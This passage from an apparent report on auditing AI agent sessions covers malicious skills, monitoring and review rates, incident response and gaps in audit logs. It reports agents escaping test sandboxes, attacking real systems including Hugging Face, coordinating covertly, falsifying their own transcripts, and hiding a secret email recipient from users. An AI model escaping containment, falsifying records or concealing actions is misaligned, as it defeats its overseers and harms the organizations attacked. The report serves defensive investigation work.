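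A second model may do better if its task is to argue against the first. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a check for cases that Claude Opus 5 had rated severe. GPT-5.6 Sol argued as strongly as it could that the bad behaviour hadn't happened, then decided whether the rating should stand.

The second stage may dismiss a real attack. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested language-model systems on 1,247 security alerts and warns against judging them only by how few alerts they pass on to analysts. In its tests, systems that retrieved no records about an alert often dismissed real attacks. An empty search result may mean that the model searched for the wrong thing, so it's safer to require at least one relevant record before closing an alarm.

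Random sampling is a poor way to find rare attacks. If a person reads 100 of the 10,000 sessions, there is about a 5% chance that the sample includes any of the five harmful ones. Choosing sessions by risk can work much better. Suppose 500 of the day's sessions used a new or recently changed skill, and four of the five harmful sessions were among them. A full audit of those 500 would find 3.3 harmful sessions on average and raise about 59 false alarms, using 24 million tokens. That is nearly as many harmful sessions as the rules found across all 10,000, with a tenth of the false alarms. This approach depends on the company correctly guessing which sessions are risky, so a small random sample of the rest is still worthwhile as a check.

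Reviewers also need a limit on their workload. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long cases wait and how long each review takes. It also suggests slipping known bad cases into the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. A company could include a few recorded attacks by malicious skills each week. If reviewers miss half of them, hiring more people may help less than sending each person fewer alarms.

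### What companies report about their own reviews

The largest published reviews of agent sessions come from AI companies checking their own internal agents for unwanted behaviour. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) compiled the figures in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. OpenAI's account of its internal coding agents implies that its monitoring escalated 0.001% to 0.01% of sessions for review. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or 0.1% to 0.2% of the total, and people read about 50 of those.

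At OpenAI's highest rate, the company with 10,000 sessions a day would pass one session a day to a person instead of 593. Rates this low are possible only because automated filters discard almost everything. At Anthropic, about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts reaches a human reader, so the result depends heavily on how well the filters work.

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organization GovAI, explains why outsiders can't tell how well the monitoring works. Anthropic and OpenAI both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many then pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every session that employees had independently flagged, but this is weak evidence if employees notice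 only obvious cases. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of synthetic attacks that reach reviewers, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection.

None of these figures concern malicious skills, and a company that uses third-party skills shouldn't copy the rates, because it may have fewer sessions and more dangerous inputs. The measures GovAI proposes would suit it well, though, because it can run a harmless test skill that tries to send out a fake key and time how long its reviewers take to respond.

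### Searching old sessions for a skill later found to be malicious

Some attacks pass every check and are discovered only when a researcher or registry publishes a warning. The company must then find which of its past sessions used the malicious skill. If the harness recorded digests, this is a simple database search. The investigator takes the digest of each malicious version from the warning, or computes it from a copy of the files, and retrieves every session that loaded one of those versions, along with its user and machine.

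The search should also cover the skill's name, its source and any network addresses in the warning, because searching by digest alone misses copies that have been even slightly altered. Network logs can reveal machines where the skill ran but the harness recorded nothing. The investigator can then sort the results by how far the skill got.

| Finding | What may have happened | First response |
|---|---|---|
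| Installed, but the agent never opened its instructions | Its description was in the model's context | Check the description for hostile instructions |
| The agent read the instructions | It may have followed them with its own tools | Read all later calls in the session |
| A script, hook or monitor ran | The code could read anything the user could | Treat the user's passwords and keys as stolen |
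| The code contacted an address in the warning | Data has probably left the machine | Revoke the credentials immediately |

No company has published a search by skill digest, but Anthropic has run a much larger search for another purpose. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic checked its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

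A later search covered about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, then had Claude read the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the three known incidents again, along with a fourth from January that the company had discovered in August, and no others of similar severity.

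Anthropic had to search this way because the kind of behaviour it was looking for could take many forms in a transcript. The first scan cheaply ruled out 98% of the transcripts. A company searching for a known skill can get a much shorter list from a single field, if it was already recording that field when the skill ran.

### Responding to a confirmed case

Once a reviewer confirms that the invoice-format skill stole the payment key, the company should first preserve the evidence. It should copy the session log, the operating-system trace, the network log and the skill's folder to a separate machine, and suspend any automatic deletion. If it has the tools, it should also save the contents of the affected machine's memory, which may include a program that was never written to disk. The compromised agent shouldn't help with any of this, because the hostile instructions may still be in its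 context.

The second step is to isolate the machine by disconnecting it from the network and stopping the agent. It's better to leave it switched on until someone has saved its memory. An administrator should also disable the skill on every other machine and block the address that received the key. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends having the authority to stop an agent, pause its work and revoke its access. The reviewer on duty should have that authority in advance, so nobody has to wait for a manager at night.

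Next, the company uses a clean machine to revoke every credential the skill could have read. A complete operating-system trace can narrow the list to credentials in the files the script opened. Without one, the list includes all the keys, passwords and browser logins available to Dana's account. Changing a password may not end sessions already open, so the company should end those separately. It should then check each service's log for anything the thief did with the credential. If the thief is already using a key, someone should revoke it immediately while a colleague preserves the evidence.

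The fourth step is to remove every copy of the skill and whatever it left behind. Copies can survive after a registry takes the skill down, so the search for digests and names has to include shared folders and private repositories. The skill may have changed the agent's memory files, standing instructions, hooks, MCP settings or model address. It may also have created a scheduled job that downloads the skill again. Tracing forward from the moment the agent loaded the skill shows which files changed afterwards. If the trace is incomplete and the script ran outside a sandbox, reinstalling the machine is safer than trying to find every change.

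The company should undo the damage only after the skill is disabled, because an active skill could repeat it. Administrators can restore files, cancel payments that haven't cleared and remove any hostile code the agent copied into projects. They should also look for false information in the agent's work. If a skill made an agent falsely report zero malaria cases, somebody has to correct every document that used the figure.

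Finally, the company sends a report of the incident to the users who had the skill, the registry that listed it, the payment service and anyone whose data was stolen. The customer list in Dana's case contained personal data, so a company covered by the EU's GDPR would generally have 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the authorities. The report should include the skill's digest and the attacker's addresses so that others can run the same search. *SkillAtlas* (2026) proposes a shared library of reviewed attack traces, which could help others recognize an attack even if the files have changed.

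### How quickly a review has to happen

The malicious script sent the key to the attacker two seconds after it started, so no later review could have prevented the theft. But the attacker didn't use the key to download the customer list until about 98 minutes later, so a review in that time could have prevented the download.

Suppose the review detects the theft and the company needs 30 minutes to confirm the alarm and revoke the key. With hourly reviews, the company would revoke the key within 90 minutes of the theft, just in time. With one review a day at an arbitrary hour, it would have about a 5% chance of being in time. A review at midnight would detect the theft almost 14 hours after it happened. If the thief had used the key within five minutes, even hourly reviews would have been too late. A key that expires after a few minutes, or a check before the script runs, would protect better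 against a thief that fast.

The time an alarm waits for a reviewer also counts. With 593 alarms a day and five minutes for each, the company would need slightly more than two people reviewing around the clock to keep up. With only one, the queue would grow every day and hourly scans would make little difference. Alarms about payment keys and customer data should therefore go to the front of the queue. Ciocarlie and colleagues note that an attack is much harder to contain when the alert comes hours after it began.

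For some actions, any delay in detection is too long. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a deleted backup, which is gone by the time an operator receives the alert. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes StepShield, a benchmark that scores a monitor on whether it detects harm and how early.

Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. The company began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates to July 21. In all four cases, the transcripts existed the whole time, but nobody had searched them for this problem.

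Anthropic has since added a faster check, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A classifier detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations to look for escapes from before the classifier existed.

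## What the record cannot show

Even a careful review done promptly leaves some questions open. If the company in Dana's case had kept every record it could, including the harness log, an operating-system trace, a network log and the payment service's own log, those records would prove that the invoice script opened the file with the payment key and contacted an outside server a second later. They would be weaker evidence of what the script sent, who was to blame and what else happened.

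### Did the data leave?

Because the script encrypted what it sent, the record doesn't show whether it sent the key. The evidence of theft is that the script read the key and then contacted a server it didn't need for formatting an invoice. That is reason enough to revoke the key, but it isn't proof, because a badly written script that reads its settings and then sends a usage report to its developer would leave nearly the same record.

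The customer-list download at 11:40 makes theft far more likely, although the thief could have got the key from an earlier leak. An attempt to use a decoy key that exists only on Dana's machine would be better evidence, since the key must have come from there.

It's harder to prove that data didn't leave than that it did. The size of a transfer can rule out bulk theft, since a two-kilobyte transfer can't have contained a 50-megabyte customer list. But it usually can't rule out the theft of a key, which is often only a few dozen characters long and fits in almost any request.

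A single shell command can also start a process that keeps running after the session. The harness log then has one entry for the command and one for its result, and both look complete. If the process sends a file that evening, the company will have a record of it only if its trace is still running. The script may also have scheduled a job for later. The operating system's scheduler starts that job, so a trace that follows only the agent's own processes will miss it.

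When an agent calls a remote MCP server, the company's log contains the arguments the agent sent, but it doesn't show whether the server's operator kept a copy or passed the data on. Only the operator, who may be the suspect, could have a record of that.

### Which skill caused the call?

A script's actions are easy to trace to its skill, but calls the model makes itself are much harder to trace. Suppose three skills and a web page are in the model's context when the agent adds an unfamiliar address to an email. If the address appears in only one of the four texts, that text is almost certainly the source. But if the agent copies in a colleague who isn't involved, any of the texts could have prompted it, or none. The log shows that the call came after the agent loaded a skill, but that would be true even if the skill had no influence.

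An investigator can test the link by replaying the session without one of the texts. If the agent copies in the colleague in 18 of 20 replays with a skill loaded, and in none of 20 without it, that is good evidence that the skill tends to have that effect. It is weaker evidence that the skill had that effect in the original session, because a model's output varies between runs and the web page may have changed. Replays can also mislead if two skills contain similar instructions. Removing either one alone would change nothing, so the investigator might wrongly clear both.

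Finding the step that caused a failure is difficult even without an attacker. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, in which the best of three early methods identified that step in only 14.2% of cases.

Delegation leaves another gap in the record. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that passes a task to a second agent, which picks a third-party skill that calls an outside service. The log lists the second agent as the caller, but not who started the task or how the skill came to be involved. Their own tool, Aegis, records the immediate caller and the session, but it does not record the full chain of delegation behind the call either.

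### Changes outside tool calls

An agent's behaviour can change without any tool call. When a conversation gets too long, the harness replaces older parts with a summary (compaction). It may also save notes to memory, merge them later, or return to an earlier point after a mistake. Shah and Kathrotia call these steps state transfers and argue that many failures start there. A transfer can let in unchecked text, lose something important in a rewrite, or restore an earlier state incompletely.

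Suppose Dana starts a session by telling the agent not to send anything outside the company. A hundred steps later, the harness summarizes the conversation and leaves out her instruction. The agent then emails a file to a supplier. The model no longer had the instruction, but an auditor who compares Dana's message with the email would conclude that the model disobeyed her. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average.

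Memory can hide the source of an instruction. In one study, an agent read a manipulated product page, saved its instructions to memory and later followed them on other websites. The log of the later session would contain no visit to the original page. Merging notes can also make a doubtful claim look official. For example, an agent might note that, according to a web page, suppliers can change their bank details by email. If the harness merges this note with others and drops the source, the agent may treat the claim as company policy. Researchers found this kind of loss in 48 of 49 combinations of memory systems and models.

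Even a log of every request to the model may not show everything that influenced its output. To save work, the server that runs the model may keep intermediate results from text it has already processed. If the harness abandons a line of work and returns to an earlier point, those results can still influence the model, although the abandoned text is no longer in the request. In one study, this changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Clearing and rebuilding the stored results fixed all 25, but a company that uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't check what the server has kept.

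Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a record at every transfer. The record identifies the text that went in and the text that came out, with the source and trust level of each. It also lists which of the user's constraints a summary kept, which approval covered an action, and which saved state the harness restored. An investigator can then start from a prohibited action, find the memory entry behind it and trace that entry back to the web page.

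The test used 240 scripted runs. Half were harmless, and each of the others contained a planted fault of one of six kinds, such as a dropped constraint or a reused approval.

| What the record contains | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Responsible step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard events from the agent's run | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
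| State transfers, with fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| State transfers, full record | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The tool-call log detected 20 of the 120 faulty runs. Each kind of fault had 20 runs, so the log may have caught one kind completely and missed the other five. The comparison favours the new records because the researchers planted faults at the points those records cover. A plain tool-call log would do much better against Email Skill, because the extra recipient appears in the arguments. There were no false alarms in 120 harmless runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

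The records average 524 bytes, and the fixed checks typically take less than a tenth of a millisecond. Checking whether a reworded summary still contains a constraint takes an extra model call, and hostile text can mislead that model too. The design assumes that the harness records events truthfully. It doesn't solve the problem of agents acting through unrecorded channels or attackers flooding the log with events.

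### Did the user want it?

A good audit trail can prove that somebody using Dana's account approved a payment before the agent made it. It cannot show whether she read the prompt. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment let a clearly dangerous command through, so an approval click is weak evidence of what a person wanted.

The agent may also do more than the user approved. Shah and Kathrotia describe how an agent can reuse a single approval when it retries a step or resumes after a crash. A log with one approval and three identical payments proves that Dana agreed to at least one. She probably didn't want the other two, but the log alone can't rule out that she owed three equal instalments. To prevent reuse, the system that issues approvals has to count how often the agent uses each one.

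Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a confirmation that appears after a payment or message has gone out records consent too late. An investigator therefore needs the times of both the approval and the action, but many records have neither. In a study cited by Shah and Kathrotia, researchers ran existing agent logs through an automatic rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times, and the checker flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

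Dana may not remember one prompt among dozens when the investigator asks her about it, and she has a reason to deny approving a payment that went wrong. What she wrote before the action is usually better evidence than her memory of it. Even her written request may be ambiguous, as when a request to clean up a pull request led to a force-push.

### Was it malice or error?

A trace can prove that a script uploaded a key, but not that the developer meant to steal it, because a careless developer can write the same code as a thief. If a troubleshooting skill uploads saved credentials with its diagnostic files, its developer may have wanted the credentials, or may have included a whole settings folder without checking its contents.

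The best evidence of intent usually comes from outside the session. If the author disguised the server's address, told the agent to keep quiet, or published 30 other skills that contact the same server, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Later use of the stolen key is even stronger evidence, because an honest developer who received it by accident would have no reason to log in with it.

Even when a skill is clearly malicious, the record doesn't show who wrote the hostile lines, because that person may have taken over the repository or stolen the author's account. The skill may also not be at fault if the agent ran a command from a hostile web page in its own shell, as in Li and colleagues' test.

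Shah and Kathrotia note that finding the technical cause of a failure is different from assigning legal responsibility. If a summary dropped Dana's instruction, the cause is in the harness. Whether the harness vendor, the company or Dana should pay for the damage depends on contracts and laws that aren't in any log. Most urgent steps don't depend on the answer. The company has to revoke an exposed key whether a thief or a careless developer exposed it. Intent matters more when the company decides whether to report the skill's author, sue somebody or accept a corrected version.

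### How much is the agent's own account worth?

The agent's final reply is often the only record of a session that the user reads. With Email Skill, the reply might be "I've sent the contract to both colleagues". This is true, but it follows the skill's instruction not to mention the third recipient.

A reply is evidence only if the agent would have written something different had the facts been different. Let *H* mean that the agent sent a hidden copy, and let *R* be a reply that mentions only the two colleagues. By Bayes' rule, the odds of *H* after reading the reply are the earlier odds multiplied by

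*P*(*R* | *H*) / *P*(*R* | not *H*)

Suppose the investigator thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden copy. If the skill's instruction to conceal the copy works 99% of the time, and an agent with nothing to hide always mentions only the two colleagues, the likelihood ratio for a reply naming only those two is 0.99. That reply lowers the chance of a hidden copy only from 10% to 9.9%, so it is practically worthless as evidence. A reply that mentioned a third address would be valuable, because the agent would have had no reason to invent it.

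Asking the agent afterwards has the same weakness if the skill is still in its context. If a summary has removed the step in question, the agent may deny taking it because it has no record of it. A model can also misreport what it read or why it acted, which is why Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to write the audit record.

Some products also save the reasoning text that a model produces before it acts. If the text refers to a rule from a particular skill, for example, an investigator can look for that rule in the skill's files and check whether the logged calls fit it. But the text can be wrong about why the model acted, and a model may act on an instruction without mentioning it.

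### Did anything else happen?

An investigator who finds no second upload in the log can conclude that there wasn't one only if the log would have recorded it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of coverage can't distinguish a step that never happened from one that wasn't recorded. They suggest that explicit start and end markers may help. If the log shows that an approval check began and ended without a request to the user, that is evidence that the software didn't ask. If the check doesn't appear at all, the software may have skipped it or failed to record it.

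Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's documents, had a silent gap of this kind. The security training company Pistachio describes it in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*. One of its researchers found the gap in July 2025 while trying to trigger audit entries for a product the company was developing. Normally, when a user asked Copilot to summarize a file, the audit log showed that Copilot had opened it. If the user also asked Copilot to leave out the link to the file, the log didn't show the access. An access could also go unlogged by chance, so ordinary users may have caused gaps without knowing it.

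Sources differ slightly on what was missing. Pistachio describes the log as empty, and heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty entry. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), the entry existed but lacked the file's name. From such an entry, an investigator could tell that someone had used Copilot at that time, but not whether a departing employee had used it to read the customer list. A search for the list's file name would return nothing.

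Microsoft told the researcher that a full fix would arrive on August 17 and that it didn't plan to inform customers. Zenity's chief technology officer had apparently reported the same problem a year earlier. Companies that relied on their logs during that time had no warning that entries might be incomplete, and the fix doesn't restore details the logger failed to save.

Datadog Security Labs, part of a company that sells monitoring software, found a related gap in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Some changes to an agent's settings were not logged, although Microsoft's documentation said they would be. A vendor's list of logged events can therefore be wrong, so it is worth testing.

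A hash chain wouldn't have revealed either gap. If the logger leaves a file name out of an entry, the chain protects that entry just as it would a complete one. If the logger doesn't write an entry for an event, the next event takes the next number and the chain has no break. An intact chain therefore doesn't prove that the entries were true or that nothing is missing.

A company can test for gaps the way the Pistachio researcher found Copilot's, by performing known actions and checking that each one appears in the log. If a fault drops 5% of entries at random, 20 tests would miss it 36% of the time, and 60 tests about 5% of the time. Copilot's gap depended on how the user phrased the request, so thousands of tests with the same wording could have missed it. Tests should therefore vary the request, the tool and the type of file.

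Another approach is to limit what a missing entry could have been. Tallam argues that partial records can still set firm bounds on an agent's behaviour. For example, if an agent had only a read-only key to a database, it couldn't have deleted anything with that key, even if the log has gaps. Tallam's argument applies to a design in which every action has to pass a control point, and he hasn't proved it formally. It doesn't help much in Dana's case, because the script ran outside a sandbox and could have done anything her account allowed. A sandbox without network access would have ruled out the upload even if the log had been blank.

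### What survives when there is no log

Text the agents produced may still contain clues after the logs are gone. Nian and colleagues tested a method called implicit execution tracing, which slightly changes each agent's word choices as it writes, following a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later scan the document for these patterns and estimate which agent wrote each passage.

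In teams of four to six agents, the method credited 81.8% to 86.7% of the text to the right agent. When the researchers removed every label that identified an agent, it recovered 21.5% to 24.5% of the attribution, compared with 0% to 4.2% for the other methods tested. A random guess among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so if the score is the share of correct answers, the method did little better than guessing. But the other methods scored far below chance, which suggests that the score is stricter than a simple share of correct answers.

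The method wouldn't have helped much in Dana's case. It works only if the pattern was already active when the agent wrote the text, and it identifies which agent wrote a passage, but not which skill influenced it. It can't show whether a call broke a rule, and it can't repair an altered log. The experiment didn't include an attacker who tried to remove the pattern.

### What the Hugging Face records could support

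The best-documented reconstruction of agent behaviour so far concerns an incident that didn't involve malicious skills. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents' hacking abilities. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but many found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two employees of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

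Their main claims rest on evidence of very different strength.

| Claim | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the message board | A text search for transcripts that mention the board | The search may have missed a few agents |
| They sent over 70,000 messages and files | A copy of the board with about 1.2 million entries | The total includes an estimate for entries the researchers couldn't classify |
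| About 700 agents joined the attack | The agents' transcripts and messages | AI did much of the analysis |
| The agents worked together | Messages traced to the agents that wrote and read them | The researchers had to reconstruct the times of individual actions |
| Most wanted information about how the test was scored | AI classification of 100 agents' reasoning | Nobody checked the classifications in detail |

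The number of messages depends on what counts as one. Agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries, so counting every entry would give 1.2 million messages instead of about 70,000. To check coverage, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had small gaps, they estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of that activity. They also found some communication outside the board.

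Coordination is the best supported of the broader claims because two independent records, the agents' transcripts and the message board, agree. One agent's transcript shows it writing a request, the board contains the message, and another agent's transcript shows that agent reading the request and acting on it. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work directly or indirectly from a single coordinating agent. An agent's own view of events was less reliable. The agent that started the board apparently believed that others had discovered messaging independently, when it had inspired them.

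At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries. Agents had found a way to replace part of the harness, the software that carried out their tool calls, so a transcript could list one command while another ran. The researchers found only small, obvious tests, and the steps that set them up were still visible, but they couldn't rule out subtler falsifications, which would be harder to find. Shah and Kathrotia's design assumes that the harness hasn't been compromised, so it doesn't cover this case.

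Motive was harder to establish, even though the researchers had the agents' raw reasoning, which few companies would have. An AI system classified 97 of the 100 agents as interested in the scoring program and 89 as interested in solutions to their tasks. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scoring program for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The researchers considered these two motives hard to separate. A company investigating a skill would usually have less evidence of motive because its logs don't contain the skill author's reasoning.

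The transcripts were often millions of tokens long, so the researchers also had to trust GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, at a cost of about $400,000 in usage credits. The same model had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They found no sign that it had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

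The transcripts also don't show why many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12. The researchers think some outside process shut them down, because the agents' output included no mention of running out of budget.

### Records for developers and records for everyone else

OpenAI could give the investigators transcripts, staff time and computing power, which someone harmed by an agent usually lacks. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public documents about agents, including 46 research papers, and found that 37 clearly described records of the agent's actions. Only six made clear when a person or rule could stop an action, four described an independent check of the result, two described how to repair damage, and one described how an affected person could challenge a decision.

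Public descriptions thus cover what a developer needs for debugging much better than what an outsider needs to hold a company to account. The researchers chose documents with a lot of technical detail, so the counts don't represent all agents, and a company may have a complaints process that its technical papers don't mention. But keeping a trace doesn't by itself give an affected person a way to use it. If a booking agent cancels the wrong passenger's flight, the airline may have a complete log while the passenger has no notice, no reference number and nobody to contact.

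The customers on the list stolen from Dana's company are in the same position. They need to know which of their details the thief took, when, and whom to ask for help. Giving them the harness log is unnecessary and could expose other people's data. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving each group its own view of the record, tied to the same action identifier, so that an investigator can trace a customer's complaint to the relevant entry.
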